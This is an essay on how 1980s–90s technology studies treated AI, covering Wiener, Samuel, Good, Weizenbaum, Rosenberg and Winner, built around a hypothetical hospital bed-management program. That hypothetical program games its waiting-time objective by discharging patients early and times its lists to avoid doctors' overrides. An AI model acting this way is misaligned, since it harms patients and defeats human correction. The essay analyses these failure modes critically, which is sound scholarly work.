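# AI as social artifact and AI as goal-directed agent in the technology studies of the 1980s and 1990s

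## Two ways to describe a machine that does harm

Technology studies draws on sociology, history, anthropology and political theory to examine how people make technologies and what those technologies do in society. In the 1980s and 1990s some of its scholars turned to artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them. Most of them described an AI program as a social artifact, a product of human choices, institutions and interpretations. In this description, people pay for the program and sell it, users make sense of it in their own ways, and someone ought to answer for it when it goes wrong. A smaller group, mostly computer scientists, described an AI program as a goal-directed agent, a system that selects actions by their likely outcomes, and worried that it might bring about the wrong outcome.

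A common summary of the period fits some authors better than others. According to this summary, critics in technology studies all held designers and institutions responsible for the harm machines did, and none saw danger in a machine's objectives. An objective here is the outcome or measure that a system's choices tend to bring about, whether or not its makers intended it.

### The hospital program

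Suppose a hospital buys a program to manage its beds. The managers tell it to shorten waiting times, measured as the average number of hours a patient waits for a bed after arriving. Each morning the program lists the patients to send home. After a few months it begins listing people too early. Waiting times fall, and some of the patients come back sicker than they left.

A scholar who sees the program as a social artifact starts by asking who chose to measure hours of waiting rather than readmissions or deaths. Perhaps a ministry publishes a league table of waiting times and the chief executive's bonus depends on it. The vendor gets its contract renewed, while patients suffer, as do the relatives who have to stay home from work to nurse them. The scholar also asks who is responsible. The contract may describe the program's lists as "recommendations", which leaves the blame with doctors who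 have under a minute to read each one. An investigator can study all of this while knowing very little about how the program works inside.

An engineer who sees the program as a goal-directed agent wants to know what else it would do, besides discharging patients early, to keep the number low. It might also turn ambulances away, or move people from the waiting room to a trolley that counts as a bed. The managers care about both waiting time and harm to patients, but the program ranks plans by waiting time alone. It will therefore choose a plan that saves one minute of waiting, however much more harm that plan does, even if nobody programmed it to ignore harm.

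The engineer also asks whether the program would resist correction. Suppose doctors override the list with probability p, and an override raises the waiting time from W₀ to W₁. The expected waiting time is then W₀ + p(W₁ − W₀), so lowering p reduces it. If the program can predict when doctors override, and can time its lists to arrive at the change of shift when nobody reads them, the aim of reducing waiting time that favoured early discharge now also favours fewer overrides. The program doesn't need to dislike doctors to do this, but it does need a model of them, some action that affects them, and a search wide enough to connect the two. A program without these keeps printing bad lists but doesn't resist being switched off.

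The remedies also differ. Correcting the objective leaves in place the league table that will produce the next bad measure, and sacking the chief executive doesn't stop the program from ignoring H. The engineer's questions add little if the program applies a fixed rule, such as "discharge after four days", because a history of who wrote the rule and why covers nearly everything worth knowing. They add more when the program can find ways to meet its objective that nobody thought of.

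### AI and technology studies around 1980

Most AI of the early 1980s relied largely on fixed rules. The commercial success was the expert system, which applied rules taken from human specialists to a narrow field. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to suggest antibiotics for serious infections, and Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to check that customers' computer orders had all the right parts. When such a system gave bad advice, an engineer could usually find the rule that produced it, and often the specialist who had supplied the rule.

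Planning programs contained explicit goals. They descended from the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, which *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) described to readers of *Fortune* as reasoning in terms of means and ends. The program compared the present state with the goal, looked for an operation that would reduce the difference, and set up a subproblem whenever it could not yet apply that operation. Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT used the approach to imitate an investment trust officer, and his program predicted the officer's portfolios down to the number of shares. In such work, the programmer wrote the goal, and the program represented little besides the problem.

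The United States military paid for much of the research. In 1983 the Defense Department's research agency began Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme costing about a billion dollars, whose plans included a driverless vehicle and a battle-management system. Few of the builders thought they were making something dangerous. Mirowski (2003) recounts in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years* that Shaw rejected the science-fiction threat and saw AI as a way past the limits of operations research, the mathematics of military and managerial planning.

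Technology studies was younger than AI and had much less money. In the 1970s, sociologists in Edinburgh and Bath had begun to use social processes to explain why scientists accept the claims they do, and in the early 1980s some of them applied the same method to machines. They would not explain a design's success by saying it worked best, because people first had to agree on what counted as working. Political theorists and historians came to the subject separately. Hardly any of these scholars had yet written about AI.

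### Wiener on the wrong purpose

By then the worry about machines with goals was decades old. Alan Turing raised it in 1951. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him as supposing that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), stated the worry more fully in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* printed in May 1960.

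Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that a machine can produce things nobody put into it, so people cannot assume they can always step in and change its course. His example was a program that played checkers. A simple game program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also uses the record of past games to work out which weights go best with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, such a program could beat the man who had written it. The programmer had chosen the factors, but the weights came from the games, as did tactics he had not foreseen.

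When a machine learns in this way, its designer no longer understands how it reaches its conclusions. Wiener allowed that people might in principle understand any machine sooner or later. But he worried that a machine much faster than its owners may finish the job before they understand what it is doing, and so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In the hospital, the discharge lists might come in every morning but the readmission figures only once a quarter. Joseph Weizenbaum later built on Wiener's point in his case against handing decisions to computers.

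In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine trained on war games may win on points but destroy the nation, if the rules for victory leave out national survival. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they had better make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

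None of this requires a machine that resists its owner. The owner of the bottle factory could have stopped production on any day, but he lacked information. Wiener came closest to describing a machine that resists when he made a comparison with slavery. He argued that masters want slaves who are both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A clever Greek slave, he reasoned, must often have dominated his Roman owner. This is an analogy, and Wiener did not explain how a program might come to behave that way. His argument is strong and specific about what else a machine might do in pursuit of its purpose, but only suggestive about resistance to correction.

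### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program of the day, answered in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, and it has no will (extract in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel added that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is also an illusion.

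This reply to Wiener fails because Wiener's argument does not depend on a machine with a will. A purpose "put into the machine" is a human purpose, badly stated. Eight years earlier Wiener had said outright that the danger lay only in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not in an independent will. Samuel (1981) preserves the quotation in comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, and thought the early paper level-headed and the later fears "largely unjustified". Samuel also seems not to have noticed how much the phrase about subsidiary intentions concedes. Early discharge is a subsidiary intention, derived by rule from the instruction to shorten waiting times, and the managers who gave that instruction did not necessarily foresee the result.

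Samuel had a better argument, which Burck reported in 1964. He held that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence it copies, so human control will grow along with the machines. He also said that his own program beat him through speed and perfect memory, doing in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This is hard to reconcile with his claim about control, since a person who needs years to check a few seconds' work is in the position Wiener described. Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He put the chance of building it at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

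### Good and the docile machine

The British statistician I. J. Good expected someone to build more or less that machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he thought it would probably be a very large artificial neural network, a web of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. People would train it by reward and punishment, much as adults teach a child, without first having to solve the problem of what words mean. If Good was right about that, people could build a capable machine without understanding how it thinks, and Samuel's guarantee fails.

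Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote the passage nearly always omit this proviso and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declared that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good was arguing for building it, and he valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times one economist's estimate of what John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world. He conceded, however, that he was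 unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, and that the human race might become redundant.

The paper barely discusses why a machine might fail to be docile. Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and answered that the machine could gradually improve itself instead. He had come closer to the question in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), where he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". By the lecture's definition of learning, an organisation with an aim and a procedure for achieving it learns if it uses experience to improve the procedure. Learning in this sense doesn't change the aim,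 so with more experience the hospital program gets better at shortening waits but still doesn't account for the harm it left out at the start.

### Having a goal, seeming to have one, and answering for one

Wiener wrote about purposes and Samuel about a will, and they disagreed partly about whose purposes a machine's actions express. Their exchange mixes three things that are useful to separate.

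The hospital can test whether its program has a goal, in the sense of an objective, by forbidding early discharge and observing what the program does. A program that applies a four-day rule will stop, while one that searches for low waiting times will find another way to achieve them. The test concerns only the program's behaviour, so its makers' intentions do not affect the result.

Describing the program as having a goal is an attribution, which means crediting a person or thing with a property such as intelligence, intention or responsibility. A nurse makes one when she says that the program "wants the beds". In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976), John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, argued that ascribing beliefs or wants to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. By that standard, the nurse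 is right if the program will look for another way to get the beds when she blocks the first, as a determined bed manager would. If it only counts to four days, she has misled her colleagues. People also attribute goals for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A vendor, for example, may want the product to look clever.

Whoever is responsible for a harm must explain and repair it, and can be blamed for it. A program can have an objective without being something a hospital could discipline or a patient could sue. Samuel attributes all of a machine's intentions to its programmer. The philosophical paper *Machine Intentions* generalises this argument, holding that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. Tracing intentions in this way doesn't settle how to divide the blame in the hospital case, where the programmer wrote only a search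 procedure, the managers supplied the measure and the ministry supplied the league table. Perhaps none of them ever thought of sending a sick patient home.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener repeated that a goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek its owners' goals. He also attacked the people he called gadget worshipers. One of their motives, he thought, was to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it on a device that people presume to be objective but don't fully understand. He compared this to the blank cartridges issued to a firing squad. A manager who tells a family that "the system discharged her" is using the program in the same way. Burck also listed the fear that computers would beguile people into abdicating their decisions. He thought this fear would become academic if machines ever surpassed human brainpower, because their judgments would then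 be superior too, but that follows only if the machines are pursuing the right purpose.

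## Weizenbaum on decisions computers should not make, 1966–1985

Joseph Weizenbaum, a programmer, took up Wiener's worry about machines that exceed their owners' understanding. He was born in Berlin in 1923 and fled Nazi Germany with his parents at thirteen. In the 1950s he worked at General Electric on a system that processed checks for the Bank of America, and in 1963 he moved to MIT. There he wrote a program that could hold a typed conversation in English, and people's reactions to it made him a critic of his own field.

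### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program that ran on a shared computer at MIT. Each user typed on a typewriter connected to the computer, and the typewriter printed the program's replies on the same paper. Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle of *Pygmalion*, whose speech improves with teaching.

ELIZA scans a sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a list of keywords. Some keywords outrank others, and the program replaces the keyword it has found if it finds a higher-ranked one. If it reaches a comma or full stop after finding a keyword, it deletes everything that follows, so it works on only a single phrase. It then tries the rules attached to the keyword. A decomposition rule cuts the phrase into pieces, and a reassembly rule builds a reply from some of them.

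Weizenbaum's example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The decomposition rule (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, splits it into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The program replaces the 3 with the third piece and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It doesn't use the meaning of "hate", and would treat "pity" or "owe money to" the same way. If the user typed only "It seems that you hate", the rule would fail because there is no "me", and the program would try the next rule. The last rule for "you" matches any phrase containing that word. If a sentence has no keyword, the program prints a generic remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

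In the conversation printed in the paper, a user types that her boyfriend made her come there, and the program replies "Your boyfriend made you come here". She says he finds her depressed, and it replies that it is sorry to hear she is depressed. Many lines later, after talking about her father, she types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program has only retrieved a stored phrase, though the question reads like the remark of a therapist who has been waiting for the right moment.

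The keywords and rules made up a "script", which Weizenbaum kept separate from the program so that anyone could write a new one. Scripts existed in Welsh and German. The famous one, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the doctor says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the doctor has some purpose in asking. ELIZA's users made the same kind of assumption. They credited it with background knowledge and insight, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

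### From the reactions to the book

At first Weizenbaum expected the effect to wear off. Once someone explains a program in plain language, he wrote in the same paper, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks he could have written it himself. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, traces this attitude to a 1962 article about a program that played five-in-a-row. In that article, Weizenbaum proposed that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program could measure his success as the percentage of observers he had fooled, multiplied by the time they took to catch on.

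Weizenbaum often told the story of his secretary, who knew that ELIZA understood nothing she typed, yet reacted as if he had walked in on a private conversation. Fuchs-Kittowski, an East Berlin colleague, recalls in the memoir *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* (2023) that psychologists wanted to use the program for actual therapy, which Weizenbaum called cheating. Others took it for a general solution to making computers understand language. Angus writes in *Wisdom and Machines* (1979) that Weizenbaum had claimed to solve only a limited problem, and argued that no general solution was possible because everyday talk depends so much on its context.

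These anecdotes do not fully support Weizenbaum's claim of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, asked whether the users were really confused, or whether many of them knew they were talking to themselves and found it useful. Nobody had checked. A secretary who wants privacy while she types about her life may, like a diarist, not believe that anyone is listening.

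Weizenbaum spent the early 1970s developing his unease into *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), with help from Lewis Mumford, a critic of technology. Mumford had written of a "megamachine", a society organised like a machine with people as its parts, and of a "myth of the machine", the faith that technology will solve every human problem. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) borrowed the second phrase to criticise how people respond to large data banks. They correctly see a threat, he wrote, but ask what electronics would make the data banks safe instead of asking whether they need them.

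Mumford read the whole manuscript, and Weizenbaum credits him in the preface with the advice that it sometimes helps if a member of the scientific establishment repeats what humanists "have been shouting for ages". In March 1976 Weizenbaum wrote to Mumford that John McCarthy of Stanford had accused him of learning his prose style from Mumford and could not understand why Weizenbaum looked so pleased. Mumford's influence also shows in Weizenbaum's choice of target. Fuchs-Kittowski reports that friends often heard Weizenbaum say "I'm not an AI critic, I'm a critic of society".

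### Why "correct" decisions are not enough

The book, subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*, starts its argument from a distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding, in Weizenbaum's sense, is a kind of calculation. Once someone has fixed the criteria, a person or a program can work out which option meets them best. Choosing takes judgment, which he thought no procedure could supply. In the hospital with the bed program, picking the patients whose discharge will shorten the wait most is a decision. Weighing a shorter wait against a relapse is a choice, and managers who simply accept the morning list have replaced that choice with a calculation. Weizenbaum quoted Hannah Arendt's remark that American policymakers who took pride in being rational "did not judge; they calculated".

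Weizenbaum saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. He doubted its socialisation, by which he meant the knowledge a being gains from its experience of the world. A computer's experience must differ from a human being's, so its intelligence will always be alien to ours "with respect to a certain range of human affairs". He could therefore reject the claim that a clever enough machine would acquire judgment along with everything else. Lederberg disliked much of the book but found this part persuasive. He agreed that compassion and judgment require a lifetime of being human.

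Weizenbaum acknowledged that Dendral, a Stanford program for analysing chemical compounds, contained more knowledge of chemistry than many chemists with doctorates had, but he objected to using computers in courtrooms and psychiatric clinics. He wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and can also flip coins. They may even arrive at correct decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He would therefore have objected even to a program that handed down the same prison sentences as the wisest judge in the country, because of how it had arrived at them.

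Weizenbaum did not give enough support for the step from "alien" to "unacceptable". A judge who grew up in another country, or in a monastery, was also socialised differently, and nobody bars him from the bench for that alone. Weizenbaum's argument requires machines to differ from people in kind in the affairs where the difference matters, but he had no test for identifying those affairs.

The fullest attempt to state Weizenbaum's argument precisely came from a critic, Bruce Buchanan of Stanford, who had helped build Dendral. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot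 describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy. Buchanan pointed out that people sometimes want to be treated as anonymous units, for instance when they vote. He also found Weizenbaum's practical guidelines too broad. Weizenbaum wanted researchers to renounce anything that substitutes a computer for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and anything with irreversible side effects they cannot entirely foresee. Buchanan thought the second rule would rule out almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century.

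At a conference near Vienna in 1979, Weizenbaum offered computer scientists a shorter rule: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do." Hardly anyone could disagree with it, but it leaves out his most disputed claim, that computers should not practise psychotherapy or pass sentence. People may do both, so that prohibition rests entirely on his argument about alien intelligence.

### Programs nobody understands

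Weizenbaum had another argument, first set out in *Science* in 1972, that doesn't depend on any view about empathy and applies just as well to payrolls or air defence.

Weizenbaum began by calling the computer an autonomous machine, by which he meant one that runs for long periods on an internal model of some part of the world, without needing sensors or a driver. Such a machine need not have goals. A clock is autonomous in this sense because its mechanism models the movement of the planets.

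Weizenbaum then distinguished programs based on explicit theory from those that are not. Mathlab, an MIT program for applied mathematics, is of the first kind. If a user thinks one of its results is wrong, and nobody has made a programming error, then he is disputing a mathematical theory and can take it up with mathematicians. Much of the software on which governments and armies relied had no theoretical basis. Weizenbaum described it as "enormous patchworks of programming techniques strung together to make them work", and gave as examples the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games.

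Such a program grows over years. A team writes the first version. Someone notices a bad result and adds an exception, and a colleague later adds an exception to the exception. By the time an organisation depends on the program, most of the people who wrote it have left, and no one person or small group can explain how it works. People then act on criteria that nobody can state. They also become afraid to change the program, because any large change may stop it from running, so they keep adding patches.

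If the hospital's programmers add thirty special cases to the bed program over a decade, and each may or may not apply on a given morning, there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, about a billion. The programmers can understand every special case individually and still not know what the program will do when eleven of them apply at once.

Here Weizenbaum cited Wiener's 1960 article. He used its point that people may understand a machine too late, but not its warning about wrong purposes. The chapter on incomprehensible programs in his 1976 book centers on the same worry. His emphasis on understanding fits his subject, because people may no longer know what a patchwork program as a whole is for. Wiener's checkers program had one clear purpose, to win, and only its methods were obscure. The programs Weizenbaum described also did not learn, and became obscure through staff turnover and haste rather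 than through learning and speed, as in Wiener's article.

Weizenbaum's student Ronni Rosenberg worked the idea out in more detail in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), a master's thesis he supervised at MIT. It opens with a long passage from Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* about people who must take the technical systems around them on faith. Rosenberg also reported that a vice-president of the computer maker Burroughs considered incomprehensibility the industry's most serious problem, though her footnote gives the source only as "Hearsay".

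In her thesis, Rosenberg sharpened the concept by arguing that whether a program is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to comprehend it and for what purpose. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. She also counted the people who design, maintain and use a computer as part of the "computer system". She worried most about the incomprehensibility that arises when people can no longer connect such a system with the problem they believe it is solving. Designers translate only the parts of a problem that are easy to program, while users go on supposing that the computer deals with the whole problem. The system's real purpose then differs from the one they perceive.

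Users need not be especially foolish to defer to a computer. Rosenberg wrote that a user who cannot follow the program can either do by hand the work the computer was supposed to save him or accept the output. Most accept it, and their reliance turns into trust that they have no grounds for. A doctor with forty names on the discharge list and half an hour before rounds faces the same choice.

Weizenbaum wrote in 1972 that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'" and that people then have no basis for challenging it. Rosenberg asked who could be responsible for a system that had evolved into its present form and had no real author. Some people had suggested making the computer responsible for its share of the decisions, but she couldn't see what that would mean for anyone affected by them.

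Weizenbaum certainly did not intend this to excuse everybody, as it would if read literally. He was describing what people in such organisations come to feel and can get away with. Buchanan understood him this way, summarising the claim as one about managers and physicians who "do not feel responsible". In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview with MIT's student newspaper, Weizenbaum rejected as "profoundly false" the idea that science and technology follow a logic of their own. He called it a rationalisation that lets people say someone else will do the work if they don't. He also denied that scientists could plead ignorance of how others would use their inventions. They might not know in an abstract, ideal society, he said, but in the United States of 1985 it was perfectly obvious that the military would be first in line.

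Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron that without computers, the banks of the 1950s might have had to decentralise to cope with the flood of checks. The system he helped build let them carry on as they were, so he considered the computer a conservative force. He did not think about this while designing the system, because the technical problems were "a whale of a lot of fun".

Weizenbaum and Rosenberg did not think that all large programs must end up like this. In a remark preserved in the thesis and quoted by Berry, Weizenbaum said that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are "models of very robust theories". Rosenberg concluded that the usual technical remedies, such as structured programming and mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, mostly make the program clearer without changing the larger system. Even if a proof shows that the bed program minimises waiting time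 as specified, the hospital will still be sending sick people home.

### The quarrel of 1976

In a somewhat heated review of the book, McCarthy traced its positions to "new left" politics and warned outsiders that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum (1976) called this indecent in *A Response to John McCarthy*, a five-page answer he sent to Stanford by network mail in April. He then went through the five main points that McCarthy had found in the book and accepted one outright, that computers should not be programmed to do certain tasks.

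The first claim McCarthy listed as Weizenbaum's was that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum replied by quoting the page where he had written that machine intelligence has no bound. He also denied having said that researchers should give up on a problem after twenty years without success, and cited a passage in which he had written nearly the opposite. The text supports him. McCarthy had mistaken an argument about what computers ought to do for one about what they can do, and later readers have often made the same mistake.

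McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed about psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost by it. He feared that a machine's patients would learn to see themselves as objects, much as some surgeons come to see everyone that way after years of cutting. He gave no evidence for this prediction, but his question about loss is more substantial. Whoever runs the machine must define a cure in terms it can register, perhaps as a score on a questionnaire, and the definition may omit what mattered most to the patient. This is close to Wiener's point about wrong purposes, but Weizenbaum reached it by thinking about people and the meaning of "cure", without assuming that the machine pursues anything.

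Stanford planned to issue the reviews by McCarthy, Lederberg and Buchanan together. Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan in September that he would let his answer to McCarthy stand and reply to nobody else. Buchanan's review had not made him angry, and he thought it deserved a more careful response than he had time to write. In the draft review he sent McCarthy in March, Lederberg (1976, *Weizenbaum book*) wrote that people who deify machines "deserve the human sacrifices" that may result from their neglect of moral responsibility. After Weizenbaum pointed out how that could be read, Lederberg revised the sentence to warn that people who abandon moral decisions to machines could "once again ignite the holocaust". Lederberg (1976, *Weizenbaum book reviews*) assured Buchanan that he had altered "ONE sentence", but he had also added a passage on psychotherapy.

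Buchanan and Lederberg disagreed with Weizenbaum about incomprehensible programs in nearly opposite ways. Buchanan treated the problem as a defect that programmers could repair. He argued that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and that a competent manager understands the basis of the program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. This works well for programs like his own, which had a theory behind them and could display it. It helps less with the doctor who has forty names on a list, because that doctor will not read forty explanations either.

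Lederberg was prepared to accept programs that people did not understand. He doubted that people could write out in detail the programs that hard problems would need, so he wanted researchers to start with a human design and let it evolve through "the dynamics built into the starting program itself". He thought they should treat the result as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience", rather than trust it because its designers were clever. Of everyone in the dispute, Lederberg came nearest to describing a machine that develops beyond its makers' plans, and he was in favour of it. His safeguard works where mistakes do little harm and show up quickly, but the owner of Wiener's bottle factory learned of his mistake six months too late.

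### Ignorance and objectives

The book seems to contradict itself on a point that bears on whether machines have goals. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (Weizenbaum 1976), an excerpt from one chapter, describes the programmer as the sole lawgiver of a universe, whose programs "compliantly obey their laws". Weizenbaum wrote that no emperor ever had such dutiful troops. Yet elsewhere in the book he describes programs that are no longer under anyone's control.

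A patched program follows every one of its instructions, but nobody knows their combined effect. Arthur Samuel had claimed that a machine puts out only what someone has put in. Weizenbaum could have agreed and still been alarmed, because the people who put it in had left the company. Following instructions doesn't settle whether a program has an objective, however, since a program that searches for the shortest wait follows its instructions too.

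Most patchworks have no objective in this sense. If the hospital blocks early discharge, a program made of accumulated exceptions will print an empty list, print a strange one, or crash. It cannot look for another way to achieve anything. A program can also have a clear objective and still baffle people. *What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture slide on Weizenbaum from the University of St Andrews, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move, but everybody knew its moves were meant to win the game. Whether people understand a program is therefore a separate question from whether it has an objective, and Weizenbaum's argument concerns understanding.

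The two are more alike if the staff count as part of the system, as Rosenberg proposed. Suppose the hospital's programmers keep a patch only when the average wait goes down afterwards. After ten years, the program will favour short waits as reliably as if someone had written that aim into it, although no line of it mentions waiting time and no programmer set out to discharge sick people. If the hospital then forbids early discharge, the program cannot adapt by itself, but together with its programmers it will find another way to shorten waits within a few months, because they will go on trying patches and keeping the ones that work. This larger system does have an objective, quite possibly one that nobody chose. But employees do the searching, and they work slowly and can refuse. Weizenbaum put his hope in that refusal, and Buchanan reports that the book ends by urging readers to find the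 courage to say no.

An incomprehensible program and a goal-directed program can both be hard to correct, but for different reasons. The incomprehensible patchwork is hard to change because it breaks when people alter it and the hospital can't get through a morning without it. A program that has learned to send its lists at the change of shift avoids correction because avoiding it keeps the wait short. A hospital can deal with the first problem by rebuilding the program on a theory someone understands and keeping a paper procedure in reserve, but those measures would not stop the second program from timing its lists to avoid correction.

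Weizenbaum came closest to describing a machine with its own ends when he used the phrase "alien intelligence." He allowed that its intelligence might have no limit, and he thought it would decide human affairs on grounds no person should accept. Someone worried about the machine's objectives could start from the same description and ask what it would do to achieve them, but Weizenbaum asked who had given it the job. His argument explains how a wrong objective could go unnoticed for years, since people who cannot follow a program cannot tell by reading it whether it is aiming at anything. They would have to block one of its usual methods and watch what it did next, and a hospital that needs the list by seven every morning will be reluctant to try.

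## Winner on the politics of artifacts, 1977–1999

Weizenbaum was one of the MIT colleagues who commented on drafts of the first book by Langdon Winner, a political theorist who had studied at Berkeley. In the preface, Winner traces the book to a speech he heard at Berkeley in December 1964, in which the speaker told the crowd that there comes a time to put your body on the gears of the machine and make it stop. The machine was the university. Winner often used words such as "system" in the same way, to mean people and equipment together, and much of his writing about technology makes sense only with this meaning in mind.

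### What it means to say technology is out of control

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) studied the belief that technology has escaped human direction and follows its own course. He called this idea autonomous technology. He thought it "patently bizarre" on the surface, but found it among novelists, scientists and politicians. The physicist Werner Heisenberg had written that the spread of technical civilisation had gone far beyond human control. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed runaway technology for the crimes of the regime he had served. Winner rejected Speer's excuse but was interested that so many readers found it intelligible. He proposed to treat the belief as a symptom and work back to the experiences that produce it.

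Winner's chief source was the French writer Jacques Ellul, who used the word "technique" for the whole body of rational methods in every field of life and wrote about it as though it were a person with plans. Winner was more careful. He started from Kant, for whom a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself and heteronomous when it obeys laws from outside. For technology, the outside law would presumably be human will, so to call technology autonomous is to deny that human will governs it. A lorry rolling downhill with nobody in the cab is autonomous in this sense. It is less clear whether Winner also thought technology gives laws to itself, as Kant's definition requires.

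Winner argued that people describe technology as runaway when their usual assumptions about tools fail. They assume they understand what they have made, though each specialist understands only a small part of it. They assume they control it, yet weapons programmes and motorway networks seem to grow by their own momentum. They also assume a tool is neutral and does good or harm depending on how people use it. Winner gave this last assumption the most attention because he thought tools can change what their users want.

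### Ends cut to fit the means

Winner thought large technical systems often involve what he called reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". In the usual picture of tool use, someone decides on an end, picks a tool, and judges the result by that end, but Winner thought this had become the exception in such systems.

One of Winner's examples is speed-reading, which treats words per minute as the purpose of reading. Another is the American college entrance examination. A computer could score pencil marks in boxes but not an essay, and an official of the testing organisation reported that teachers would stop requiring writing if the test left it out. Schools adjusted to what the machine could score, although nobody had decided that writing was unimportant.

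This adds a difficulty to Wiener's warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. Wiener assumed that the owner still knows what he wanted and can compare it with what he got. In the hospital with the bed program, managers once wanted patients well cared for, but after ten years of waiting-time reports they may come to mean short waits when they say "good care". Anyone checking the program's purpose against theirs would then find no discrepancy, although the patients are no better off.

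Winner also applied the idea to whole organisations. Large technical systems are expensive, and their parts depend on one another, so their managers need predictable surroundings. An outside body that can set new goals for the system is a source of uncertainty. Winner argued that at some point it becomes easier to control the goals than to follow them, and he described five ways of doing this. A system can escape the market by buying its suppliers or signing long contracts. It can influence the agencies that are supposed to regulate it. It can look for a new task after finishing its original one, as NASA did after landing men on the Moon. It can use advertising to create the needs it serves, or announce a threat or shortage that only its own expansion can relieve. Some power companies did the last two at once, promoting appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy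 crisis.

Winner did not claim that all large systems behave like this, or that such behaviour is inherently wrong. His evidence consists of well-chosen illustrations. He suggested testing his model by working out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending fitted it rather than the usual one, but he did not do this. A sceptic could reply that bureaucracies without much technology also look for new missions. In his account, the special role of technology is to raise the stakes, since a rocket programme has far more equipment and contracts to protect than a committee does.

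### Whose aims?

In these passages Winner writes that a system "may decide" to do something, and he describes success and failure from the system's point of view. He uses "system" to mean a large aggregate with human beings "fully present, acting, and thinking", and he attributes the behaviour to the aggregate. NASA's search for missions is the work of its engineers and administrators, helped by contractors and by cities that depend on the contracts.

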